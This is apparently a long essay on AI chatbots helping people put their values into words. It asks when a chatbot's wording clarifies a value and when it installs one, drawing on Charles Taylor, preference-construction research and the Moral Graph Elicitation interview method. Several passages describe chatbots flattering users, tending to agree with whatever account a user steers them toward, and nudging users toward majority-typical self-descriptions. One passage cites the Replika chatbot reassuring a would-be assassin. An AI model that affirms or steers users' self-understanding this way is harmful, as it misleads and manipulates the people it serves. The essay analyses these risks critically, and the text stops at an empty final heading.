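# Conversational AI as co-author of what people say they value

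## Putting a value into words with an AI

An elicitation dialogue is a conversation meant to bring out what a person values. People have long had such conversations with friends, priests, therapists and interviewers, and many now have them with chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that generate text). The result is an articulation, a statement of something the person cares about. When an AI asks the questions and suggests the phrases, the articulation has two authors, and it can be hard to tell which of them supplied the value.

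In an invented case, a drug company offers Denise, a hospital pharmacist, a job that pays a third more. She tells a chatbot that the job looks good on paper but something about it feels off. The chatbot asks whether she would miss seeing the patients her work helps. Denise says she probably would. Last week a man whose doses she had spent days adjusting walked out of the ward, and that was nice. She would also miss the other pharmacists, who are funny. A few messages later the chatbot says it sounds as though "hands-on impact" matters more to her than money, and Denise says, "That's it." She asks for a short note to think over at the weekend, and the chatbot writes that she values meaningful, hands-on impact and wants a career that honours it. On Sunday she tells her sister that she has always been a hands-on-impact person.

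### Where the AI's words came in

Denise hadn't mentioned patients before the chatbot asked about them. If it had asked about her new manager, or how much say she would have over her day, she might have given a different answer that was equally true. The philosopher Charles Taylor made the same point about opinion surveys in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, long before chatbots: whoever picks the propositions for a questionnaire already relies on some understanding of what the respondents value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of integrity. To find out whether someone values integrity, you would ask how they weigh truth-telling against kindness, or about keeping promises under pressure, and you would need a fair idea of what integrity is to know to ask those questions.

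The AI then gave a running summary that turned "that was nice" into "hands-on impact", ranked this above money, which Denise had not done, and left out the funny colleagues. A summary in the middle of a conversation has more influence than it seems to, because the next question builds on it.

The final statement added "meaningful" and "career". It is also the only part of the conversation that anyone is likely to read again.

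The chatbot's phrase was a clarification if it made explicit a concern that already guided Denise, but an installation if it left her with a commitment that came from the AI and does not rest on her own concerns or reasoning. Telling the two apart takes tests that use more than the transcript. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it becomes hard to separate what users would have reported themselves from options the model suggested and they simply accepted. The same difficulty arises in an example they imagine as a success, in which an assistant clarifies that a user who asks about health means "vitality and joy" and not "longevity optimization". The user may have meant that, or may have accepted the phrase because it sounds nicer.

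Denise's "that's it" doesn't settle the matter either. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) draws on C. Thi Nguyen's point that people can have the pleasant feeling of understanding something without actually understanding it, and that they tend to stop inquiring once they have that feeling.

### What counts as a value

People who try to state their values mostly state something else. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, met this problem when they built a chatbot to interview people, and they responded by settling on a definition. Following Taylor, they define values as criteria that a person uses in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend. You check that it is open, and you look for somewhere intimate enough to talk.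 Both are criteria, but the opening hours matter only because you need somewhere to meet. Intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what you want the friendship to be.

Denise's situation can illustrate the contrasts. If she would rather work at the hospital than at the company, that is a preference. It ranks two options without giving the reason, and Edelman and colleagues complain that the ranking looks the same whether it came from inner ambition or outside pressure. If she wants to pay off her mortgage by fifty, that is a goal. She can reach it and be done with it, and it probably serves some further purpose. "Never take a job in sales" is a rule. It settles a type of case in advance, and one can still ask what good it protects. "Patients before profits" is a slogan. She may use the same words to express something that means a great deal to her or to show which side she is on.

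Her value, if she has one here, is closer to keeping track of the people she treated. When she chooses work, she looks for the chance to learn what became of them, and she thinks doing so is part of being a good pharmacist. Unlike paying off a mortgage, this has no end point, and she could carry it into a different job. Klingefjord and colleagues record values in roughly this form, as lists of what a person attends to when choosing.

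Without such a definition, any kind of statement can count as a value. In an earlier public exercise in writing principles for an AI, the shared "values" included the statements that the AI should be fun, should not give advice and should always do the right thing. Klingefjord and colleagues reasonably ask whether people who vote for one of these statements have a particular value in mind, and whether it is the same value for each of them.

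The definition has drawbacks, though. The paper acknowledges that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is a bit vague. The definition also isn't neutral about what people may care about. The paper compares possible guides for an AI that advises a Christian girl considering an abortion. One is the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader". Another is a participant's criterion about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience who can give her perspective. That is a decent thing to look for, but a believer could fairly object that it leaves out obedience, which was the point of the rule.

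### Why the wording matters

The commonsense view of self-description is that a person already has a value before describing it, and the description is accurate or inaccurate. If that were right, we could in principle judge Denise's note simply by comparing it with the value she already had.

Taylor argues that the words we have for our feelings can shape them, but that we can't make a description of ourselves true just by adopting it. People who acquire a finer vocabulary of emotion often gain a finer emotional life too, so the vocabulary does more than label feelings that were already there. A good novel may show you an emotion you had not been aware of, and there is no clear line between becoming better at spotting it and becoming able to feel it. Taylor also rejects the idea that "thinking makes it so", because sincerely calling something your value isn't enough to make it your value.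 Other people can sometimes see that a description we have gladly adopted is in bad faith or wrong-headed.

The remaining claim is that human beings are self-interpreting. When Denise looks inward, she finds something she has already partly interpreted through the way she lives and the words she has for it, and a better description changes it. Taylor's *Self-interpreting animals* (online since 2012) traces this idea through Dilthey and Heidegger. *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life*, by the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2022), quotes a passage in which Taylor explains that calling a table brown doesn't change the table, whereas articulating something still confused or half-formed is "to shape our sense of what we desire or what we hold important".

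For Taylor, though, any living agent already experiences a situation as having some meaning before any words, a sort of "proto-interpretation". Denise's feeling that the offer was off was one of these, so the chatbot had something to clarify and could get it wrong.

So neither a person's agreement nor a change in their behaviour is enough to show whether an elicitation dialogue clarified their values or installed new ones. People sometimes agree with false descriptions of themselves. And Taylor holds that an interpretation clearer than the one a person has been living by will alter their behaviour once they make it their own, so change can also result from clarification. A dialogue that left Denise exactly as she was might have failed to clarify anything.

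Taylor argues from ordinary experience, not experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown. A borrowed phrase may change what someone cares about, or the person may forget it within days.

### Strong evaluation

The words that reshape more than others belong to what Taylor calls strong evaluation, which means judging one's own desires and options as higher or lower, worthy or unworthy, and not only as more or less wanted. Michiel Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018) explains it with an ice cream at the beach. You pick vanilla over strawberry because you feel like it. Tomorrow you may feel like strawberry, and today's choice won't commit you to vanilla. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. Now suppose that while you are eating the ice cream you see a child drowning. In a sense you still want the ice cream, but you don't weigh the two desires by strength. You judge saving the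 child to be worth more, and you would think less of yourself if you had to argue yourself into it. If you woke up one day without any concern for drowning children, you would be frightened and couldn't dismiss it as a change of taste.

Taylor's concept of strong evaluation builds on Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Taylor added a judgment of worth, which considers what sort of person one would be in acting on a desire. Meijer points out that strong evaluation also applies to emotions, characters and whole ways of life.

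Denise can treat her job offer as an ice-cream question, weighing more pay against a longer commute. Once she wonders whether taking it would be selling out, she is evaluating strongly. She might also have called it growing up, or looking after her family. Each phrase describes the same move to the same company, and each implies a ranking. So a chatbot's choice of adjective is seldom just a matter of style. Osler imagines telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work and being told that having it was brave. "Brave" is a judgment, and Osler notes that the speaker might never have seen the episode that way.

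Taylor's *Sources of the Self* (1989) describes the standards in strong evaluation as independent of our own desires and choices, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that our descriptions help make things matter to us. Meijer suspects that Taylor never quite settled the concept. A workable reading is that words shape a person's grasp of what is worthwhile, but the person believes that grasp can be right or wrong about something they don't decide. On that reading, Denise can be mistaken about her values and care that she is.

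Osler observes that people ordinarily work out their stories about themselves with other people too, whose questions and reactions lead them to emphasize some things and play down others. But a sister who has known you for thirty years will question your description of yourself as the quiet one, while a chatbot usually has only your account to go on and tends to agree with it. Osler also thinks people may defer to a chatbot more than they would to a sister, because it feels like company yet seems impartial.

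### How the phrasing gets made

A language model writes by computing how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the conversation so far, then selecting one, adding it and repeating. Developers first train the model on a huge body of writing, which makes it fluent, and then post-train it to make its answers more like the ones they want. In a common version of post-training, which Klingefjord and colleagues describe, paid workers compare possible answers, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. So "hands-on impact" had to be a likely continuation of what Denise had written and the sort of phrase raters tend to approve of, but it could meet both requirements without being the best phrase for her. There is also reason to expect similar phrasing for different people, because very many users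 talk to a handful of models, each with one training history, and vague remarks about job offers resemble one another to begin with. Some randomness in the selection varies the words, but mostly among similar alternatives. A phrase that a model favours can therefore reach far more people than a friend's pet phrase would.

### Where these conversations happen

People sometimes put their values into words with an AI during public consultations on how AI should behave. Klingefjord and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an AI should consider when someone brings it a contentious question, such as the one about abortion. Other consultations collect views without such a dialogue. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the company's written specification for its models. *CoVal*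 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) went further and tried to elicit the values behind people's preferences between model responses. A statement given in a consultation may shape a product that others use, so a distortion in its wording could also affect them.

People also put their values into words with an AI in research interviews. Anthropic first tried its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, then used it for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which had respondents in 159 countries.

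Tools for self-reflection, such as the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa, are meant to benefit the user. Osler notes that many people use general chatbots as therapists too. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 studies in human-computer interaction, describes current systems as having moved "from tools to co-authors", which makes ownership of the resulting words an immediate design problem.

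Ordinary advice may be the most common setting for putting values into words with an AI, and the least visible. Denise wanted advice about a job and never set out to state her values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude models and catalogued 3,307 distinct values that the models stated or displayed in their replies. When people ask for advice, nobody tells them that their values are being elicited or asks them to approve a statement at the end. A statement may still be stored, since chatbots with a memory feature carry what users have told them into later conversations. Osler gives the example of a user who once mentioned trying to be a better sister. When she later asks what to do with a free weekend, the chatbot suggests visiting her sister.

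### From first question to stored statement

A designer, or someone judging a design, can follow Denise's note through the decisions that produced it and the ones still to come:

1. Say what would show that the wording clarified a value of hers, and what would show that it installed one.
2. Choose what to ask her, and how to ask it.
3. Decide whether she or the AI writes the first draft.
4. Turn her answers into a written statement.
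5. Ask her whether the statement is right, in a way that lets her say no.
6. Test whether the dialogue changed her value priorities, meaning the importance she gives to each value relative to the others.
7. If hers is one statement among thousands, combine them without making them alike.
8. Decide who stores the statement, how she can revise it and what anyone may do on the strength of it.

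## When help with wording clarifies a value and when it installs one

Anyone who wants a chatbot to clarify people's values without installing new ones has to decide what would count as evidence of each. That depends on how fully formed people's values are before someone suggests wording for them, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about this.

In another invented case, Ruth has nursed on the same surgical ward for fourteen years, and the hospital wants her to become its manager. She would earn more, work weekdays and hardly ever see a patient. Over two evenings she talks it through with a chatbot. She describes sitting up with a man the night before his amputation, and a shift with two nurses for twenty-eight patients, when she told a frightened woman she would be back in five minutes and came back two hours later. The chatbot suggests that Ruth values "being fully present with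 the person in front of you", and later that she values "a ward where nobody has to rush". She likes both wordings, but the first is a reason to stay in her current job and the second is a reason to take the promotion. By the end of the second evening she has settled on the second wording.

### What was there before the words

On the commonsense view, a statement of Ruth's values is right if it matches the values she held before she opened the chat. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes two versions of this view from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Values may be like body temperature, which people try to report and sometimes get wrong, or like the multiplication table, which they simply know.

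Much of medicine assumes that patients already have values to clarify. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review of methods for helping patients decide, defines values clarification as sorting out what matters to someone for a particular health decision, which suggests that something already matters to them. According to *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a good decision about joining a medical study matches the features that matter most to the informed patient. The paper treats personal values as fairly stable and preferences as more fluid. Matching is most convincing when a relative has to decide for someone who no longer can, because the relative can rely only on what that person cared about before.

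Tversky and Thaler also describe a very different view, that people often construct their preferences while someone is questioning them. They illustrate it with a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours this view.

Some of that evidence comes from the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked players to choose between two bets and later to name the lowest price they would sell each one for. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, so neither choice is a mistake. Players chose the two bets about equally often, yet they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so.

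This inconsistency is serious because you could sell such a player the long shot at their own high price, let them swap it for the safer bet they say they prefer, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again, keeping the difference each time. It also occurs outside gambling. When Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

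Slovic's explanation is that a question draws attention to whatever resembles the answer it asks for. People asked to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually not far enough, whereas people asked to choose focus more on the odds. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with rewards such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Sceptical economists, some hoping to discredit the result, reran the experiments and kept finding it. Two teams eventually eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are missing from a chat about one's career.

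If neither the player's choice nor the price was clearly the real preference, a statement has nothing definite to match. Even so, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people have basic values, and have to build specific preferences from them because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. Ruth has no ready-made preference about ward management, but she hates leaving people frightened and could use the money. On this view, the chatbot clarified a value if it and Ruth built the statement from her concerns, and installed one if it supplied the concerns itself.

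It is unclear how much of what people care about is this easily shaped. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, which looked at how people rate states of health, found that preferences may develop during questioning for only a minority. A bet for a few chips is also very different from a nurse's sense of what she owes a patient. The pattern suggests, but doesn't establish, that construction matters most for unfamiliar trade-offs.

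Ruth's conviction that you don't abandon a scared patient is probably long-held and firm. But she may never have had to ask herself whether sitting with patients matters more to her than running a decent ward.

Taylor differs from both in holding that an articulation partly makes the value it describes but can still distort it. He developed this view in a 1976 paper that, as Meijer notes, he later revised as *What is human agency?*. Before the chat, Ruth felt bad about the woman who waited two hours, and she already took the feeling to be shame about herself. With the new wording, it becomes closer to anger about the staffing. Her value after the chat doesn't match her value before it, yet she may now understand that night better.

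Matching an earlier answer therefore can't be the whole test on either of these views. If people construct an answer during the conversation, there may have been no single earlier answer to match. If Taylor is right, even a good articulation changes what it describes. But matching can still rule out some wordings. If the chatbot had told Ruth that she values authority, and nothing in fourteen years of nursing had suggested it, she would have grounds to object on all three views.

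### Changing one's mind for a reason

Suppose Ruth did learn something on the second evening. Then "clarification" is too weak a word, because she now cares about rotas in a way she didn't before. "Installation" is unfair, because she has her own reasons for caring. Her change would be a reasoned revision, meaning a change in a value that the person can explain as an improvement from their own experience, whoever suggested it. Without this category, a designer has to either treat every change as damage or call every welcome change clarification.

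Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that a change from one moral view to another is an improvement if the change itself removed an error. Proving one view better than another seems to require a standard that both sides accept, and in deep disagreements there often isn't one. Looking at the change itself avoids this problem, because you can know the later view is better without judging both by an outside standard.

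He illustrates the idea with eyesight. You walk into a classroom and think you might see an elephant. You shake your head, rub your eyes and look carefully, and you see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. What you now believe is far less likely than your first impression, but you trust the second look because you know that rubbing your eyes helps you see clearly.

People can go through the same kind of step with their feelings. In one of Taylor's examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that you can't do both. Once he sees that you can, his confusion clears up and he is sure that he loves her. In another, Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings out of a constant sense that they are cheating him. He comes to see that he had been assuming, without putting it into words, that the eldest is owed more. He would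 never have agreed to that principle, and once he notices it, he can't defend it and drops it. Taylor also allows for a step in which someone notices a relevant consideration they had been ignoring, often because they had a motive to.

Two features of Taylor's account matter for chatbots. First, someone else can start the process. Taylor imagines a friend talking to Joe, or a social worker talking to Pete, and offering an interpretation that exposes his confusion. Taylor thinks this is the most common form of practical reasoning. So the fact that someone else supplied the words doesn't count against the result. Second, Taylor claims only that Pete's new view is less wrong than his old one, and Pete may improve on it again later.

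But almost everyone who changes their mind tells a story like Pete's. People who join a sect say they were confused before, and so do people who leave. Taylor borrows a partial safeguard, applied mainly to science, from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves without a mover, and they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the barrel. Galileo's approach solved the problem and also explained why they had been stuck. Nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which moving from Galileo back to Aristotle is the gain. The same check is worth trying on a change of values, although sometimes a change in either direction can plausibly be described as an improvement.

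### Five tests

These views suggest five questions to ask about a wording:

1. Does it fit choices the person made before the conversation?
2. Does the person prefer it to rival wordings?
3. Does the person still hold to it after learning where it came from?
4. Does the person still hold to it when the AI is gone?
5. Can the person say what the change corrected?

If values exist before the words for them, past choices are the obvious place to start, but Ruth's can support whichever wording you already have in mind. She has turned down the manager's post twice, and she swaps shifts to see patients through their recovery, which fits the wording about presence. But she might have refused the post whatever she valued, because both times her sons were small and the manager's day began before school did. She has also spent years writing complaints about staffing, which fits the wording about the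 unhurried ward.

Habit can mislead in the same way. Taylor points out that a hopeless addiction to smoking wouldn't show that one ought to smoke, even though a smoker's past choices fit "I value cigarettes" perfectly. Past choices can help identify a stated value that has no basis in a person's life, but they are a poor way to judge a change in values, because they count against anyone who has just learned something. While Pete was bullying his siblings, his behaviour fitted the principle he now rejects.

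Asking about rival wordings makes sense if answers depend on the question, because it at least gets more than one answer. Ruth prefers the unhurried ward to being fully present, but both phrases are flattering and both came from the same chatbot. Nobody offered her "I'm fifty-one, my back hurts and I want my weekends", which she might have preferred. She may also have chosen a phrase for its sound rather than its content. Her choice would be more convincing if she also picked a dull wording of the same value, such as "I want to fix the rota", over an attractive wording of the alternative. Even then, like the casino players, she might favour one wording when she has to choose and a different one when she has to say how much salary she would give up for each.

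The test of disclosure is meant to show why Ruth holds to her commitment. Suppose someone shows her the transcript and points out that the phrase about rushing first appeared in the chatbot's message, and that the chatbot gives much the same phrase to many people considering a management job. Her commitment should weaken if she held to it because she thought the words were her own or that a machine had somehow detected them in her, but not if she held to it because of the woman who waited two hours.

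People can fail or pass this test for bad reasons. Pete might well have wrongly rejected the account of his resentment because it came from a social worker his parents had talked to. Ruth could drop a good phrase because she is embarrassed to have borrowed it. She could also pass the test because she has already told her husband and much of the ward that this is who she is, and it is easier to say "I'd have got there anyway" than to take it back.

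The persistence test checks whether a value can stand without the conversation that produced it. Six months later, with no chatbot or saved note in front of her, a colleague asks Ruth why she took the job. "I got sick of telling people five minutes," she says. It is encouraging that she has kept the point, especially without the chatbot's phrase. But she is now the ward manager, which gives her a strong incentive to believe in ward management. Installed values can also last for decades, as those from an upbringing often do. And a genuine insight can fade during a hard period or give way to a better one. On Taylor's comparative account, being replaced by a better insight would not count against it.

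The last question comes from his account of error. Asked what changed, Ruth says she used to think the manager's job had nothing to do with patients. Then she realised that she had left that woman for two hours because of the rota, and that somebody writes the rota. She can name what she had overlooked and point to a night long before the chat. It would be odd for her to report the reverse change, "I used to think staffing affected patients, and then I saw that it didn't." In a year's time she could quite plausibly say, "I thought the manager controlled staffing, and then I saw the budget," but that would be a further correction and wouldn't make her earlier view right.

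A fluent person can invent an explanation like this, and a chatbot can write one for her. If the chatbot had supplied the link between the rota and the two-hour wait, Ruth's repeating it would prove much less. The test also disadvantages people who aren't good at explaining themselves. Taylor grants that people who change in this way often feel a confidence they can't put into an argument. Sometimes a person has no correction to report. If you asked Ruth what the wording about presence had corrected, she might say, "Nothing, that's just what I do." That answer would be a sign of clarification, and a designer would be wrong to score it as a failure.

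Judging by these answers, the wording about presence clarified a value Ruth already had, and the wording about the unhurried ward led to a reasoned revision. If she could have said only that the wording sounded right, installation would be the better guess, even if she preferred it and kept to it for years. Her account of what the change corrected deserves the most weight, provided the details are hers and predate the conversation. Persistence alone deserves the least weight, because clarifications, reasoned revisions and installed values can all last.

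### Too much authority, or too little resistance

Osler has two opposite worries about telling one's story to a chatbot. One is that people will give the chatbot too much authority over the story. Osler draws here on Eleanor Byrne's idea of narrative deference, in which one person takes authority over another's account of an experience central to the other's life story. Someone who has lost memories through trauma or illness, for example, may rely on a relative to say what happened. A chatbot can't tell Ruth what happened, because it wasn't on the ward, but it can still tell her what the night meant. Osler adds that its vast training data may make it seem to know better than she does.

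The other worry is that the user has too much control over a chatbot that already tends to agree. By choosing what to mention and how to prompt, users can in effect train it to affirm whatever account they prefer, so that they are agreeing with themselves when they seem to be getting a second opinion. Osler's most extreme case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 over an attempt to get into Windsor Castle and assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Chail believed he was a highly trained assassin, and his companion chatbot on the app Replika reassured him about his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis, so his case is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare. In a milder case, a cruel person could come away with a statement about valuing self-sacrifice.

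The two problems can also occur together. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot only about the times she was kind, and it replies that she is a deeply compassionate nurse. She has steered the answer, and then she defers to it as though it were impartial.

The five tests are better at detecting deference than affirmation. Disclosure may expose deference, since it checks what is left of a commitment once the chatbot's authority is gone. But a flattering account that Ruth brought to the chat herself would survive disclosure, because the words really were hers. She would prefer it to its rivals, it would last, and she could probably explain it at length. Only the check on past choices has much chance of detecting the problem, and only if someone other than Ruth picks the choices. A colleague who has worked nights with her would be better placed to pick them than either Ruth or the chatbot. Osler's argument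 is philosophical and doesn't show how often either problem arises, but it suggests that a design which consults only the user is weakest when the user is most pleased with the result.

### Friends, therapists and books

One fair objection is that people have always got their words from somewhere else. Ruth's mother, her training, a novel and a good therapist may each have given her a phrase she now lives by. Taylor's friend and social worker do exactly what the chatbot does, and he presents it as reasoning at its best. Some human co-authors would also be worse for you than a chatbot. Osler describes how families bring up childhood mistakes until it is hard to see yourself as an adult, and how a malicious partner may discourage any story in which you are capable or independent.

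I think the objection succeeds against anyone who holds that a value is suspect merely because an AI suggested the words.

 It doesn't show that the two kinds of help carry the same risks.

Scale is one difference, though a smaller one than it looks, because a bestselling book also puts the same phrases in front of millions of people. But the book's readers know that others have read the same words, and they have to work out for themselves whether a phrase applies to them. A chatbot combines its phrase with details of Ruth's own shifts, so the result looks like a summary of what she said. If three other nurses in the hospital were also given the phrase "an unhurried ward", none of them would have any reason to suspect that they shared it.

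That makes the uniformity hard for any one user to notice. Friends have pet phrases too, but different ones, and they argue with each other. Someone who asks a sister, a colleague and a priest about a dilemma will probably hear three different descriptions of it and have to choose, while asking the same model three times may produce the same description in different words.

A chatbot's advice can also be hard to discount because the chatbot seems neutral. If Ruth's sister says she should stay on the ward, Ruth can discount the advice because she knows her sister thinks managers are idle. Osler argues that chatbots are not neutral, since their training data carry social prejudices about whose stories matter and what counts as a normal life. A chatbot may therefore nudge people from marginalised groups towards accounts of themselves that fit what the majority expects. It could nudge Ruth in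 a similar but smaller way. Stories of career advancement are very common in print, and a model trained on them may describe promotion as growth and make staying put sound like fear.

The last difference is whose interests the supplier serves. Friends and therapists have interests too, but Ruth can usually guess what they are, and a therapist has professional duties to her. The interests that software serves can change overnight. Osler retells a thought experiment by Robert Clowes about Otto, a man with early Alzheimer's who keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. The company introduces a subscription, and the free version quietly replaces his places with tourist spots the company is promoting. Otto goes on trusting the list as his own memory. A company could replace a stored statement of someone's values in the same way.

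Or suppose that Ruth's hospital provided the chatbot, and that the manager's post had been empty for eight months. The chatbot could suggest exactly the same phrase about an unhurried ward, and she could have equally good reasons for accepting it. She would still want to know who was paying for the chatbot before she answered its question.

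## Choosing what to ask and how to ask it

Ruth's chatbot could have opened in at least four ways. It could have given her a list of values to rate, asked for the reasons behind one of her opinions, asked what she hopes for and fears, or asked what she pays attention to when she chooses well. She could answer all four honestly, and her answers might differ so much that a reader wouldn't guess they came from the same nurse.

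### Ratings and reasons

The best-known list is the Schwartz Value Survey, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People rate several dozen items, such as "helpful" and "authority", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Researchers combine the ratings into ten broad values, including benevolence, power and security. Because everyone rates the same items, researchers can compare Ruth with a teacher in another country, or with herself a month earlier. The survey also gives a chatbot no chance to suggest answers to her partway through.

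The ratings would be close to useless for her decision, though. Ruth would give "helpful" a 7 whether she took the manager's job or refused it. Her difficulty was choosing between sitting with one frightened patient and fixing the rota for twenty-eight of them, and both are helpful.

A list can also prompt answers that people wouldn't have thought of. In late 2025 Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing disease came first, chosen by 48%. In the company's AI-run interviews with Claude users, which had no list, only 9.4% mainly wished for AI to help solve society's problems, disease included. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ, the survey allowed three choices, and the interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer. But it makes sense that someone who would never have brought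 up curing disease would sincerely tick it on a list.

Asking for reasons gets more of a person's own thinking. Edelman and colleagues prefer reasons to bare rankings because people can debate them. If one person defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on it to protect people's dignity, each can respond to the other's reason. But people usually give reasons to persuade someone. If Ruth is asked why experienced nurses should go into management, she might repeat an argument from her union's newsletter. The argument could be good and still have nothing to do with how she spends a shift. The hospital should ask for reasons when deciding its policy, but they are weaker evidence of what Ruth lives by.

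### What people look out for

Klingefjord and colleagues built their interview method, Moral Graph Elicitation, around the last of the four questions. After the interviews, the method builds a moral graph, which is a map of which values participants judged wiser than others. The researchers start from theories that treat choosing as a search, in which a person goes through the options and keeps or drops each one by some criterion. If people choose this way, what they notice while choosing reveals their criteria.

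In this method, an attentional policy is something a person looks out for when making a certain kind of choice. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, for example, might look out for opening hours and intimacy. A policy is constitutive if the person regards it as part of living well, and not only as a means to an end, so only intimacy is constitutive in this example.

A value is then a set of constitutive attentional policies that someone often uses together in the same sort of choice. When you meet an old friend, you might look for a table where nobody will hurry you, a good moment to ask about the divorce, and signs that your friend would rather drop the subject. Together, those would make up one value. A meaningful choice is one in which such policies play a major role, so that it seems to reflect your character and some options seem nobler or shabbier than others.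 This is close to Taylor's strong evaluation, but the policies give the interviewer something concrete to ask about.

The format's main benefit is separating values that share a name. In a short talk about the method, Klingefjord and colleagues describe three people who all value honesty. One notices how saying something feels in their body and whether they can fully stand behind it. Another watches for words that listeners might take more strongly than intended. The third considers how good the evidence is. All three might give "honest" the same rating on Schwartz's survey, but they would behave quite differently when telling a friend that her business plan is bad.

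### The interview

Participants in the method's 2023 trial picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, another from the parent of a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and the third was a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken, asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to answer such a question with a rule, a goal or a slogan, so the chatbot had four strategies for getting further:

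1. It usually began with similar choices, asking what the person pays attention to when choosing by the value they are trying to describe.
2. If the person gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask about the underlying good. What does the rule make possible, and what do they notice when they decide that it is right?
3. If they were stuck, it could turn to personal history and ask for a time when they lived by this value or a similar one.
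4. If no story came to mind, it could ask about a role model, someone they admire for having the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

Suppose Ruth, a nurse, starts with "Patients come first." If asked what good the rule protects, she might say that people shouldn't be left frightened. If asked about a time she acted on it, she might describe the night before a man's amputation, when she noticed he had stopped asking questions. That detail is more useful than the rule because another nurse could watch for the same thing.

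Asking people about particular occasions can also correct their general statements. When Anthropic (2025) tested its interviewer on professionals, all 125 creative workers mentioned wanting to stay in control of what they made. But many also described moments when the AI had made the creative decisions, and one artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

Once the chatbot has a set of policies, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive for the person and not merely instrumental. It could ask whether she would be happy to stop paying attention if she got the same result anyway. If software filled every gap in the rota, Ruth would gladly stop looking at it, but if a monitor flagged every frightened patient, she might still want to be a nurse who notices their fear herself. Some cases will be harder, since many things are both useful and part of living well, and people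 may be tempted to give the nobler answer.

In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as a values card, the written statement that the method produces. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, also says that its chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds", meaning planting them there. But checking whether a policy is instrumental can't establish that the chatbot didn't plant it. A policy that the chatbot had suggested to Ruth five minutes earlier would pass the check if she had come to find it noble. A design needs separate checks for whether something matters to her for its own sake and whether it came from her.

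The trial's opening question is a further problem for anyone who wants to use the method personally. Participants first had to say what an AI should consider when advising a stranger, and only the follow-up questions were about their own lives. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a chatbot may differ from the best values for a person, for instance in therapy. Ruth might want a chatbot to be neutral about careers but would be insulted by neutrality from her sister. A dialogue about her own decision would be better if it began with her own choices.

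### Are such answers harder to fake?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this format are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because only people who regularly act on a value learn what paying attention in that way is like. A rousing speech may get people to claim the value but won't give them the details. This is plausible. Anyone can say that patients come first, but Ruth can add that the patient who has gone quiet is often the most frightened one on the ward, and it is hard to see how she would know that if she hadn't paid attention to her patients during her fourteen years of work.

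But people can pick up details without living by them. Novels and hospital dramas are full of them, and the role-model strategy elicits them directly. An impatient man may describe well what his patient grandmother used to notice. A chatbot is an even easier source, because it can list in seconds what a compassionate nurse looks out for, and Ruth then only has to recognise it. So the argument applies only to details that the person volunteers. A designer who wants that protection has to stop the chatbot from offering any details of its own.

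Honest people also describe themselves wrongly. In Anthropic's test, 65% of professionals said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work rather than doing the tasks for them. In the company's separate analysis of Claude conversations, the split was about even, with 47% helping and 49% doing. The gap could reflect different samples or people reworking the AI's output after the chat, but Anthropic also suggests that professionals may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. If people can misjudge what they did with a chatbot, they can presumably misjudge what they notice when choosing.

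Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that the format resists slogans from well-meaning people, and leave deliberate manipulation to other safeguards. Their evidence is also indirect. They had a language model rate how ideological each person's first message was, and found no correlation between that rating and whether the person later felt that their values expressed what they cared about. This suggests that people who began with slogans were about as satisfied with the result as others. But someone who had made up a value, or accepted one from the chatbot, could easily have given the same answer. In a direct test, some participants would describe a value they hold, others would pretend to hold one they don't, and readers would try to tell them apart. It would be worth running this both with and without a chatbot that makes suggestions.

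### What the method's authors did next

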